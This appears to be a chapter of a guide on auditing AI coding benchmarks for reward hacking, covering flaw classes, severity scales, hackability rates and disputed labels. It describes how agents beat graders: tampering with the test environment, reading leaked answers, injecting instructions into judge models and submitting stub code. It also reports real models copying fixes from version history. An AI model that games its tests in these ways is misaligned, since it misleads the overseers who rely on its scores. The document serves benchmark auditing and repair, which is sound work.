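Readers need to know who or what assigned the labels. If a model did, they also need to know exactly which model, what prompt it was given and which parts of the transcript it read. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting reward hacking in generated code, is unusually open about this. GPT-5.4 supplied the judgments, Gemini 2.5 Pro provided an independent comparison on earlier sets of transcripts, and a human annotator audited labels. The study also discloses that the annotator made all the decisions but had a language model's help in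 reading and interpreting the code, so the human check was not fully independent of models. METR had a related problem when it investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson write that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

The write-up should also give the share of labels that people checked for flagged and unflagged runs separately. "We reviewed 20% of transcripts by hand" could be true even if nobody looked at any run labelled clean. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be benign but did not review, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, which would be about 490 runs.

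Reading a random sample of the clean passes gives some protection against missed cheating. If reviewers read 50 and find no cheating, up to about 6% of all the clean passes could still be cheated, by the usual 95% standard. That would be about eight of the 132 clean passes in the unwarned Cybench runs. When time is short, reviewers should read passes before failures, because mislabelling a failure changes the measured tendency to cheat but not the solve rate. Kouremetis and colleagues had 599 passes across all their conditions, which a small team could read, at least in part.

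At least two people should label some of the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers. Their percentage agreement can be high even if they never flag the same transcript. If each reviewer flags five of 100 transcripts and the two sets don't overlap, they still agree on 90% of the labels. Printing the four counts (both flagged, only the first, only the second, neither) makes this visible. The write-up should also include how the reviewers settled their disagreements, and list the labels still in dispute as unresolved.

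A report should give the source of the judge's error rates, preferably a hand-labelled sample from the same benchmark, and an interval for them. In the example with 60 passes and 18 flags, the judge's chance errors alone put the number of cheated passes between about 9 and 21, and the solve rate between 39% and 51%, even if the 90% rates are exactly right. If the auditor had measured specificity on only 100 clean transcripts, the true value could plausibly be from 83% to 94%, which by itself would move the central estimate between 11 and 17 cheated passes. With only 60 passes, the auditor would do better to read them all than to refine the correction.

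## How are flaws graded and benchmarks rated?

An auditor who examines the benchmark rather than its runs gives each flaw a severity level, so maintainers know what to repair first. The auditor may also rate the hackability of the whole benchmark, so readers know how easily someone could exploit it. BenchJack's instructions use low, medium, high and critical for both.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues sorted past incidents of reward hacking by cause and arrived at eight classes, which BenchJack looks for in every benchmark.

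| Code | Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified tests the agent's code in a container that the code can alter |
| V2 | Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository holds 5,000 of them |
| V3 | Remote code execution | The grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench's database tasks |
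| V4 | Prompt injection of a model judge | An answer can contain instructions to the judge | Some WebArena tasks |
| V5 | Weak string matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right word or number | Many WebArena tasks |
| V6 | Gaps in evaluation logic | The scoring code skips a check or treats an error as a pass | MLE-bench did not count some grading errors as failures |
| V7 | Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE's reward file |
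| V8 | Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that its task does not require | AgentBench's database tasks ran with full administrator rights |

The classes overlap, so a count of flaws by class depends partly on which label the auditor chooses. For example, Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench Verified exploit to illustrate isolation failures (V1), list it under V7 in their overview of the ten benchmarks, and assign it to V6 and V7 in the detailed description. All three labels are defensible, since the grader trusts test results (V7) from an environment the agent can change (V1). Wang and colleagues also warn that the list of classes may not cover new kinds of evaluation.

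### Four severity levels without definitions

During the flaw scan, BenchJack's coding agent records each flaw in each task on its own line, with a severity level. A flaw that affects every task in the same way gets a single line. The published prompts require one of four levels but contain no criteria for telling a high flaw from a critical one, and the paper doesn't define the levels either. The closest thing to a definition is a remark that severity shows how exploitable a flaw is.

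The paper assigns severity levels without criteria, so they are inconsistent. FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench all let the agent tamper with the environment in which the grader runs. The paper rates this isolation failure critical on FrontierSWE and SkillsBench but only high on Terminal-Bench, where the exploit passed all 241 tasks. It rates the code-execution flaw in AgentBench critical, although the exploit passed only a third of the tasks there.

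AgentBench's severity level may reflect a different danger: the same flaw would let an agent take control of the computer that hosts the benchmark, though Wang and colleagues' exploit did not do this. Whoever runs that computer should treat the flaw as critical. For someone judging how far to trust AgentBench scores, what matters is that the flaw exposes 300 of 903 tasks. A single level can't convey both, so an auditor should grade the threat to the score separately from the threat to the machine.

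### One task or all of them

Most of the 219 flaws BenchJack reported affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Code execution and logic gaps were common, but an attacker usually had to find a separate exploit for each task. Isolation failures were rarer and tended to expose every task at once.

This makes a count of flaws a poor summary. On SWE-bench Verified, ten flaws that each affect a different task put at most two percentage points of the score at risk, while one flaw that affects all 500 tasks puts the whole score at risk. BenchJack's ledger lists each flaw on one line regardless of how many tasks it affects, so a report of "ten high, one critical" doesn't show this difference. Benchmark size also matters, because one task is worth 5.9 points on FrontierSWE (17 tasks) but only 0.02 points on NetArena (5,030 tasks).

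Wang and colleagues conclude that task-specific bugs barely change the hack rate, which is true of the ten benchmarks they audited because an all-task flaw was usually available and made the task-specific ones redundant. Their conclusion may not hold once maintainers have repaired the all-task flaws. On Terminal-Bench and similar benchmarks, each task has its own tests, and many small mistakes in those tests can add up to a large share of the score.

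### How minor flaws combine

An exploit can combine flaws that affect different tasks. The OSWorld exploit passed 30 tasks using a rule that passes any agent that declares an impossible task impossible. It passed about 300 others because the grader relies on data from the agent's own machine. In such cases, the auditor should count the tasks that at least one flaw exposes. Two flaws that affect 40 and 30 tasks, with 20 in common, expose 50 tasks, not 70.

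Flaws can also be harmful only in combination. To rebuild MLE-bench's hidden answers, an agent needed internet access to download the public data and a repeatable method of splitting it. Neither flaw would have been enough alone, but together they exposed 74 of 75 tasks.

According to BenchJack's instructions, several "medium" flaws can add up to a critical chain, and Wang and colleagues rate excessive permissions by what those permissions make possible. This keeps an auditor from dismissing internet access as trivial. But if every flaw in a chain is given the chain's level, one problem appears in the totals as two or three critical flaws. A clearer method is to record the chain as a separate finding with its own level and list the individual flaws beneath it. Maintainers can then see which flaw is easiest to remove.

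### Two scales that state their criteria

Software security has a widely used scale, CVSS, that scores single vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* sets out version 4.0 of the scale. The scorer chooses a value for each of several listed properties and records the choices in a short string of text, so anyone who disputes the score can see which choice they disagree with. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

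CVSS scores start from the worst case, but scorers can also adjust them using evidence about threats, such as whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw. Red Canary, a security company, lists the values for exploit maturity, which include "attacked", "proof-of-concept" and "unreported". Benchmark auditors need much the same distinction between flaws that models have used, flaws for which the auditor has built a working exploit, and flaws that exist only as suspicious code.

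The CVSS score itself doesn't transfer well to benchmark flaws, because CVSS was designed for vulnerabilities in computer systems. A grader that accepts empty replies can make a benchmark's scores worthless even though it doesn't endanger any computer.

The other scale comes from benchmarking, where it was used for a different purpose, removing bad tasks. In 2024, OpenAI hired software developers to do this for SWE-bench, which produced the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told the developers to grade every task on two questions and described each level.

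| Level | Is the bug report clear? | Are the tests fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | The tests accept every correct solution |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible reading | The tests may miss some unusual solutions |
| 2 | The report is vague, and success is hard to define | The tests may miss perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | The report is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

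For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three of the 93 developers graded each of 1,699 tasks, and the most severe grade counted. OpenAI removed every task with a 2 or a 3 on either question or with another major problem, 68.3% in total, and acknowledged that this was probably overzealous. On the fairness of the tests alone, 61.1% of tasks received a 2 or a 3 from at least one developer. Three developers judging independently would produce that figure if each flagged only about 27% of tasks, so the rule for combining grades matters almost as much as the wording of the levels.

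This scale is useful because every level has a meaning and a consequence, but it largely misses hackability because it deals mainly with tests that reject good work. A developer who noticed that bad work could easily pass had to report it as an "other issue" in free text. Nobody asked the developers to examine the harness, and BenchJack's exploit later passed all 500 tasks that survived their review.

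### What a usable severity scale needs

Neither scale can be adopted unchanged, but together with the BenchJack results they suggest four facts that should determine the level of a flaw.

The number of tasks affected is the easiest fact to establish. It limits how many points a flaw can add to a score, but the gain also depends on how well the model does without the flaw. If a flaw affects a share *a* of the tasks, and a model would pass a share *h* of those without exploiting it, exploiting it can add at most *a* × (1 − *h*) to the model's score. A flaw that affects 30% of tasks can add up to 30 points for a model that can't legitimately solve any of them, but only 10 points for a model that can solve two thirds of them.

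The auditor also has to state what an attacker must know and be able to do, including any permissions needed, such as internet access or the right to change system files. To describe the attacker's knowledge, the auditor can use the three levels from Zeng and colleagues' experiments: no help, a description of known exploits, or the grader's code.

Finally, the level should reflect whether any model has used the flaw in an ordinary run. The table shows how all four facts apply to flaws from two benchmarks.

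| Flaw | Tasks affected | Most points at stake | Knowledge and access | Known use by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld passes agents that declare impossible tasks impossible | 30 of 369 | 8 | None beyond the normal option to give up | None shown |
| SWE-bench Verified lets the agent's code change test results | 500 of 500 | 100 | Knowledge of the testing software; permission to add files | None shown |
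| Old SWE-bench Verified images contained later fixes | About 100 copied by one model | About 20 for that model | Ability to read the version history | IQuest-Coder-V1 |

A maintainer going only by the number of tasks would fix the test-result flaw first. Someone trying to explain an inflated leaderboard score should start with the version history, because a real model copied from it. The OSWorld flaw is small but takes no skill to exploit, so even an agent with no intention of cheating could benefit from it by giving up on every task.

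These facts are more useful than a one-word rating, but many readers will want the rating too. An auditor could, for example, reserve "critical" for flaws that let a model with ordinary access pass at least half of the tasks without seeing the grader's code. Another threshold might be just as good if the auditor sets it before grading and applies it to every benchmark. Under CVSS, scorers assume the worst until there is evidence otherwise. That suits a maintainer deciding what to repair, but not someone estimating how far published scores are inflated, because the lack of any known use of a flaw is relevant evidence for that estimate.

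### A grave flaw and a grave act

A flaw's severity doesn't determine how serious an agent's use of it is. An agent that sends an empty reply to a grader that accepts anything has benefited from a very severe flaw, but it may have done nothing worse than fail the task. An agent that breaks into the host computer to pass one task has used a flaw that barely affects the score, but its conduct should worry anyone who plans to deploy it. The 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which METR investigated, also has to be judged by what the agents did and whom they affected, not by the points a benchmark might have awarded.

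Some audits use "serious" in yet another sense. In the rubric Zeng and colleagues gave their AI judge, a hack is serious if the agent earned its reward by clearly bypassing the intended task, for instance by copying leaked answers or submitting a program that does nothing but satisfy the tests. This grade describes how the agent passed. It doesn't imply harm or bad intent, since the researchers had told the agents to attack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a related public dataset, Terminal Wrench, that includes both serious and "non-serious" hacks. A task may therefore count as hackable even if the only hack found was non-serious.

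### A hackability rating depends on the attacker

BenchJack's report prompt includes an instruction to rate the whole benchmark, again without criteria. The share of tasks that an attacker can hack seems a more objective basis, though for the same benchmark it can be small or close to 100%, depending on who attacks it and what they know.

BenchJack, which could read the grader's code, hacked every Terminal-Bench task it tried. The attacking models in Zeng and colleagues' October 2026 audit of 1,860 command-line tasks could not see that code. The tasks came from five collections: the original Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Pro, OpenThoughts-TB-dev and SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. Zeng and colleagues gave three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, each task's instructions and asked them to find a way to pass without doing the work.

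An attacker that passes may have solved the task rather than cheated, so Zeng and colleagues had an AI judge examine the 4,848 passing transcripts. It classified 3,632 of them (75%) as hacks. These came from 409 tasks (22% of the total), with 238 in SETA and 171 in the other four collections. The researchers checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false positives. If those 49 were typical, up to about 6% of the 409 could still be false positives at 95% confidence, which would hardly change the result.

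Such a count can be unstable. An earlier paper, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), described what appears to be the same audit in April, with the same three models, 1,860 tasks and total of 3,632 hacks. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks, which the researchers attacked again more thoroughly. After automatic classification and spot checks by hand, they confirmed 331 of the 1,860 tasks, or 18%, as hackable.

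The difference between 331 and 409 comes almost entirely from tasks outside SETA, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 90 to 171. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, it rose from 14 of 89 tasks to 47. Tasks that belong to more than one collection can't explain the gap, since both papers set out to count each task only once. The reason isn't clear, and until it is, "16% to 53%" is best treated as the finding for Terminal-Bench 2.0 with attackers who can't see the grader.

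The two approaches also find different flaws. BenchJack looked for a single exploit that would work on every task, and on Terminal-Bench it found one in the tools that the grader relies on. Bercovich and colleagues collected exploits specific to individual tasks. In 2,243 of their 3,632 hacks, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Only 428 replaced system tools, the approach closest to BenchJack's. The 22% therefore mostly measures how many tasks have weak tests of their own, and those weaknesses would remain if the maintainers fixed the shared flaw that gave BenchJack its 100%.

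The choice of attacking model can make a benchmark look more secure than it is, because a model that solves tasks legitimately instead of cheating finds fewer hacks. In the later, more thorough attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its attempts despite instructions to cheat, compared with less than 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zeng and colleagues' later experiment with 102 Terminal-Bench tasks separates the attacker's ability from its knowledge. Each model had three attempts per task, and the table shows the share of tasks it hacked at least once.

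| Attacker | No help | Known exploits described | Grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 46% | 95% |

The same set of tasks can be rated 37% or 100% hackable, depending on the row and column. None of these figures applies to Terminal-Bench as a whole, because the researchers selected tasks that a weaker model had already hacked. The figure also depends on the number of attempts. Without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of single attempts, but it hacked 37% of the tasks when it had three tries at each.

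A rating such as "high" leaves out all of this. "At least one of three models hacked 47 of 89 tasks without seeing the grader's code" is longer, but another auditor could repeat the test and compare the result. Where the budget allows, an auditor should report one figure for attackers with the grader's code and one for attackers without it. The first is closer to what a determined or much stronger model might achieve, while the second better reflects the models the auditor used.

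### A rating belongs to one version

An old rating may no longer apply once a benchmark changes. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a review by its users. The figures 14 and 47 are therefore not findings about version 2.1. Even if all 28 revised tasks were among the 47 hackable ones and every revision worked, 19 hackable tasks would remain, assuming nothing else changed. The true number could be higher, because a revision can miss the flaw or introduce a new one.

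Wang and colleagues' patches show why a repaired benchmark needs a fresh audit. A coding agent wrote the patches using BenchJack's exploits and lists of flaws. An auditor who only reran those exploits would have declared most of the benchmarks secure. BenchJack then attacked the patched versions from scratch, with the results below.

| Benchmark | Hack rate before the patch | Hack rate of the new exploit | Tasks still hacked |
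|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | 52 of 812 |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | 29 of 369 |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | 135 of 903 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | 171 of 731 |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | 400 of 500 |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | 79 of 88 |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | 228 of 241 |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | 74 of 75 |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | 17 of 17 |

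AgentBench's improvement came from its 300 database tasks, the only ones the original exploit had passed. They resisted exploitation after the patch, but a new exploit passed 135 operating-system tasks that had previously appeared safe. Those tasks may have been exploitable from the start, in which case the original 33% was too low.

Wang and colleagues found that patches lasted best when the grader read results from a process or container that the agent did not control. SWE-bench Pro's patch moved part of the grading outside the agent's container and cut off the network. The new exploit passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks but none of the 465 tasks in other languages. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE, the agent still fully controlled the environment where the grader ran, so it could tamper with whatever the patch had added. Wang and colleagues regard such flaws as design choices that no code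 patch can undo.

Separation doesn't prevent every exploit, as MLE-bench shows. Its patch kept the private answers out of the agent's container and made the data split unpredictable. But the test questions still included identifiers from the original public dataset, and agents still had internet access, so an agent using the new exploit could look up the answers.

Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of patching and attacking three times on the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked best. The hack rate fell in every round, reaching zero on OSWorld and WebArena and ending below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro.

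### What a hack rate of zero means

A rate of zero means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit. This is good evidence that the patches stopped an attacker of that strength, but another attacker might still find an exploit, because BenchJack both guided the repairs and tested them.

Zeng and colleagues tested repaired graders with stronger models than the one that had guided the repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna first attacked and repaired each of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 5 then attacked the repaired tasks. Without help, it hacked 18% of them at least once, down from 87%. When given the grader's code, it still hacked 72%. On one KernelBench task, the repair process had stopped with the verdict "robust" after three failed attacks, but Opus 5 then found another exploit that made a slow program look fast. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe "robust" as the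 point where the search stopped, not as a guarantee of security.

A hack rate can also fall because the grader rejects more work of every kind, including honest solutions. Zeng and colleagues guarded against this by checking that known honest solutions still passed, having an AI reviewer examine each patch, and asking a fresh agent to solve the task. Opus 5's honest pass rate was 93% on the original tasks, 91% on tasks repaired with these checks, and 71% on tasks repaired without them. The unchecked repairs also looked more secure. When Opus 5 had the grader's code, 58% of its attacks on them succeeded, compared with 63% on the checked repairs.

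Wang and colleagues published hack rates for their patched benchmarks but no honest pass rates, and at least two of the patches could penalise honest agents. On MLE-bench, a submission must now beat the gold-medal threshold instead of equalling it. In one competition the threshold is already a perfect score, so no agent can win gold there. On OSWorld, an agent must now take at least three other actions before it declares a task impossible, which would fail an agent that recognised the problem immediately. BenchJack's first new exploit for OSWorld met that requirement by waiting three times.

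Repeating an audit for each new version needn't be expensive. Zeng and colleagues estimate that their full process of attack and repair cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in model fees, or about $130 for a benchmark of 89 tasks. The estimate leaves out some of the judging and review.

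## How should unresolved tasks be documented?

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated check of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The check flagged 387 tasks, found 326 clean and failed with an error on the other 18. A reader told only that 387 tasks were flagged would assume that the remaining 344 were clean, although 18 of them had not been shown to be.

Most audits leave some tasks unresolved. There are four kinds, and each affects the results differently.

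| What is unresolved | Figure affected | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit failed to hack the task | Hack rate | Another attack may succeed, so the true rate may be higher |
| Reviewers can't settle whether a run cheated | Solve rate | The rate rises or falls with the label |
| The task is broken or unfair | Pass rate and solve rate | Honest work may have failed, or poor work may have passed |
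| Nobody tested the task | Any figure quoted for the whole benchmark | The result may not hold for the untested tasks |

Labeling all of these "inconclusive" would hide whether the tasks withstood an attack, which is mildly good news about the benchmark, or are broken, which is a reason to repair it.

### Tasks the exploit failed to hack

The version of *BenchJack* that auditors load into their own coding agent requires the agent to read the log of every task its exploit failed to hack and look for another approach. If every attempt on a task fails, the agent must record in its written report what it tried and why each attempt failed. But the machine-readable results file lists only the hacked tasks.

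A reader can find the missing tasks by comparing that file with BenchJack's full task list, but can't tell from it why they are missing. The nine missing from SkillsBench, for example, had failed to load, so they were never tested and their absence isn't evidence of resistance.

Even a genuine failure to exploit a task is weak evidence that the task is sound, because the benchmark has to block every route an attacker could take. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, p could be as high as 63% after three failures and 26% after ten. These limits apply only to the same attacker with the same information.

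*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent had opened the reference fix in the version history. After a patch blocked that route, repeating the recorded attack no longer worked, but one of seven fresh attempts reached a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the task's files. The maintainers removed the copy, and fresh attempts by two models then did not reach the protected material. The paper limits this finding to the agents, harnesses and number of attempts tested. It gives the separate status "structurally sealed but not yet validated for reuse" to a patched task that no agent has yet passed honestly.

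A grader's resistance to one kind of attack is also weak evidence that it resists another. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a tool for generating graders, reports an audit of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On 24 tasks, the grader's database check passed a null agent, which does nothing. On another 33, it rejected the null agent but accepted work that was almost right, so a null-agent test alone would have missed the flaw in those tasks.

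BenchJack's instructions also require the auditor to mark each of the eight classes of flaw as present, absent or uncertain, with evidence. These statuses describe flaws, not tasks, so a failed exploit shouldn't change "present" to "absent". If the agent and the grader share a container, the isolation failure is present even if the auditor never managed to exploit it. "Absent" should require positive evidence, such as the line of code that starts the grader in a separate container. "Uncertain" is right when the code looks suspicious but finding out requires running it, which the auditor couldn't do.

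For the task itself, "not hacked in ten attempts by Claude Opus 5 without the grader's code" is more useful than "secure".

### Runs whose label stays disputed

In the audit of *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues counted exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials and left 11 borderline cases uncounted. In one kind of borderline case, the agent measured its progress with an edited copy of a checking program. In another, it briefly edited a local build script. The released audit data list the 11 cases with trial identifiers, step numbers and the items the auditors judged allowed, so a reader who disagrees can go straight to the disputed action. A sentence of reasoning for each case would have made the list even better.

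Readers can also use the list to see how much the doubt affects the results. Counting all eleven would raise the rate of attempts from 1.3% to 1.7%. The original count could also be too high, because ten of the 38 counted attempts reused public worked examples, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind. Without those ten, the rate is 1.0%, and Beam has the most attempts instead of Gemini 4 Argon. Attempts were rare on any of these counts, but the order of the models is less certain.

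The leaderboard scores are probably safe, because an edited checker on the agent's own machine would not have reached the graded work.

Other audits require a decision on every attempt. Kouremetis and colleagues gave each Cybench attempt one of five labels: solved, passed by cheating, failed after trying to cheat, failed, or timed out. They had no label for undecided cases, so readers can't tell from the labels which decisions were close.

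*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* treats a pass as legitimate unless an AI judge finds evidence against it. A second AI judge then challenges the verdict, and another model settles any disagreement. To test this procedure, two of the paper's authors labelled 39 transcripts themselves and agreed on the exact label for 31. The AI judges matched all 31, but that result excludes the eight transcripts on which the two people disagreed, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. The same person was stricter in every disagreement, so a more detailed rule might have settled some of them.

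Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, show how to report disagreements and still draw a conclusion. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, looking for tests that reject correct fixes. They called a task faulty only if an AI agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report and the tests rejected that fix when run. Agents based on Claude and GPT models both upheld this verdict for 963 tasks, and only one of the two upheld it for another 128.

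Zhang and colleagues labelled those 128 verdicts as contested and recalculated their main result without them. In one sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When they counted only the agreed verdicts, the figures were 68% and 13%. The gap barely changed, so readers can rely on it without settling the 128 disputes.

Of 1,854 distinct fixes that had passed the tests, they found 26.1% to be wrong and could not determine whether another 37.3% were right. The share of wrong fixes could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 63%, so quoting only the 26.1% would present a minimum as an estimate.

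### Broken and unfair tasks

A task is unfair if its tests demand something that the description doesn't mention and the agent can't reasonably infer. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems it had audited. That is 82 of 138 problems:

- 49 had tests that demanded particular implementation details.
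- 26 had tests for functions that the description didn't mention.
- 7 had other faults.

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% is the share of flawed problems among the 138 that OpenAI audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model did not consistently solve them over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every issue they flagged. A test that rejects correct fixes makes models fail, so choosing problems that o3 struggled with also selects for this flaw. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

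The figure is also easy to misquote. OpenAI's audit found tests that fail correct solutions, but the BenchJack paper by Wang and colleagues cites it as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass the flawed tests. Tests that fail correct solutions lower honest scores, which is a different problem from a grader that can be hacked to inflate a score.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 problems for overly strict tests. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each description and its tests and rated the mismatch from 1 to 4. A task was flagged if both judges rated it at least 3. On tasks with known answers, which were mostly clear cases, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

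The judges flagged 117 tasks, or 23% of the benchmark. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard entries had solved, but 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. The rate an auditor finds can therefore depend greatly on which tasks they examine.

A separate "uncertain" status is most useful when it covers every disagreement that could change the result. Aggarwal and Hu use this status when a task's two ratings differ by at least two points, which is the case for 57 tasks. But the two judges disagreed on whether to flag 87 tasks, and the other 30, with ratings of 2 and 3, count as fair. If all 87 count as undecided, the share of tasks with overly strict tests lies between 23% and 41%.

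OpenAI's February article recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The table compares this audit with two others of the same 731 tasks.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed closely | Finding | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI agents with a researcher | 286 flagged by an automated filter | 200 broken | 27% |
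| OpenAI, software engineers | The same 286 | 249 broken | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731, by AI judges | 258 with overly strict tests | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731, over several rounds | 480 repaired or removed | 66% |

Dan and colleagues repaired 228 tasks mainly because of faults in the grading software or environment, and 15 repairs only reworded or added to instructions that had no defect, so the 66% doesn't mean that two thirds of the tasks were unfair. In 141 tasks, or 19%, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state. OpenAI's percentages describe the whole benchmark, but OpenAI assumed that the 445 tasks its filter didn't flag were sound.

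OpenAI's engineers also left some tasks without a clear status. They identified 249 of the 286 flagged tasks as broken, yet "not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286. Marking the other 37 "undecided" would have shown that they were neither clearly broken nor clearly sound.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, an AI auditor that compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them all. In one, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. On 50 biology tasks from BIXBench, BenchGuard matched 20 of the 24 problems that experts had found independently. The BIXBench result is better evidence of what BenchGuard misses, because the 12 ScienceAgentBench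 defects were all ones that BenchGuard had found itself.

BenchGuard grades its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's severity, which is sensible because an auditor may be unsure whether a serious defect is real. Its "confirmed" label means only that the model estimated the probability of a real defect at 80% or more. Tu and colleagues warn that these probabilities are uncalibrated and that experts must review the findings. In a published record, "confirmed" should mean that someone reproduced the defect or that the maintainers accepted it.

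### Tasks nobody tested

BenchJack's instructions allow sampling when a benchmark is slow or expensive to run. The sample must include at least one task of each type and at least five to ten tasks in total. If an exploit passes all ten tasks sampled from a benchmark of 500, the auditor knows only that those ten are hackable. If the ten were chosen at random, the auditor could add, with 95% confidence, that at least 74% of all the tasks are hackable, but that calculation isn't valid for a sample chosen by task type.

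How the exploit works is often a better guide to whether it would work on the untested tasks. If it attacks a grader that all 500 tasks share, it probably will. If it depends on one type of task, as the AgentBench exploit did, it may not.

A run can also leave tasks untested, as Grok 4.20's excluded Cybench run with the standard instruction did. Kouremetis and colleagues make the exclusion easy to find by marking the gap in the results table, giving the reason, and reporting the reduced total of 1,495 transcripts instead of 1,518.

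The exclusion still affects one comparison. The average solve rate appears to fall from 36.0% with the standard instruction to 34.4% with the severe one. If we leave Grok 4.20 out of both averages, the rate falls only from 36.0% to 35.8%. Most of the apparent drop comes from adding a weak model back into the average, not from the stricter wording. An auditor who excludes a run should therefore recalculate every comparison using only the models that remain in both conditions.

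### How to carry the doubt into the score

Suppose an auditor examines one model's run on an invented benchmark of 100 tasks and finds the following.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Clean pass | 38 |
| Cheated pass | 16 |
| Undecided pass | 6 |
| Failure on a sound task | 36 |
| Failure on a broken task | 4 |

The pass rate is 60%. The solve rate is 38% if all six undecided passes were cheated and 44% if they were all clean. In general, with N tasks, S clean passes and U undecided passes, the solve rate lies between S / N and (S + U) / N. To leave out B broken tasks that the model failed, the auditor replaces N with N − B.

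| Measure | All 100 tasks | Without the 4 broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 62.5% |
| Lowest solve rate | 38% | 39.6% |
| Highest solve rate | 44% | 45.8% |

On all 100 tasks, cheating therefore inflated the score by 16 to 22 points.

An auditor who leaves out the broken tasks assumes that the model would have solved them at the same rate as the rest. To avoid this assumption, the auditor can keep all 100 tasks and treat the four as unknown. With fair tests, the model might have passed anywhere from none to all four of them, so the solve rate would lie between 38% and 48%.

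The range from 38% to 44% covers only the uncertainty from the six undecided labels, so it is not a confidence interval. It assumes that the other labels are right, although judges make mistakes on those too. If the 100 tasks are a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, sampling error widens the range to about 29% to 54%.

The range also shows whether further review is worth the effort. If a buyer requires a solve rate of 35%, the model qualifies regardless of how the six cases are resolved. If the buyer requires 40%, the model qualifies only if at least two of the six are clean, so someone should reread the six transcripts.

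### Removing tasks after seeing who failed them

In the invented audit, all the broken tasks are ones the model failed. Removing failed tasks always raises the score, so readers should be suspicious if the auditor looked for broken tasks only among the failures. Suppose a check of all 100 tasks finds three more broken ones among the clean passes. Removing all seven puts the solve rate between 35/93 and 41/93, or 37.6% and 44.1%, which almost erases the apparent gain from removing the first four.

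Models can pass broken tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning used information about that parameter from later versions of the software. Such a pass may come from memory, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as a failure.

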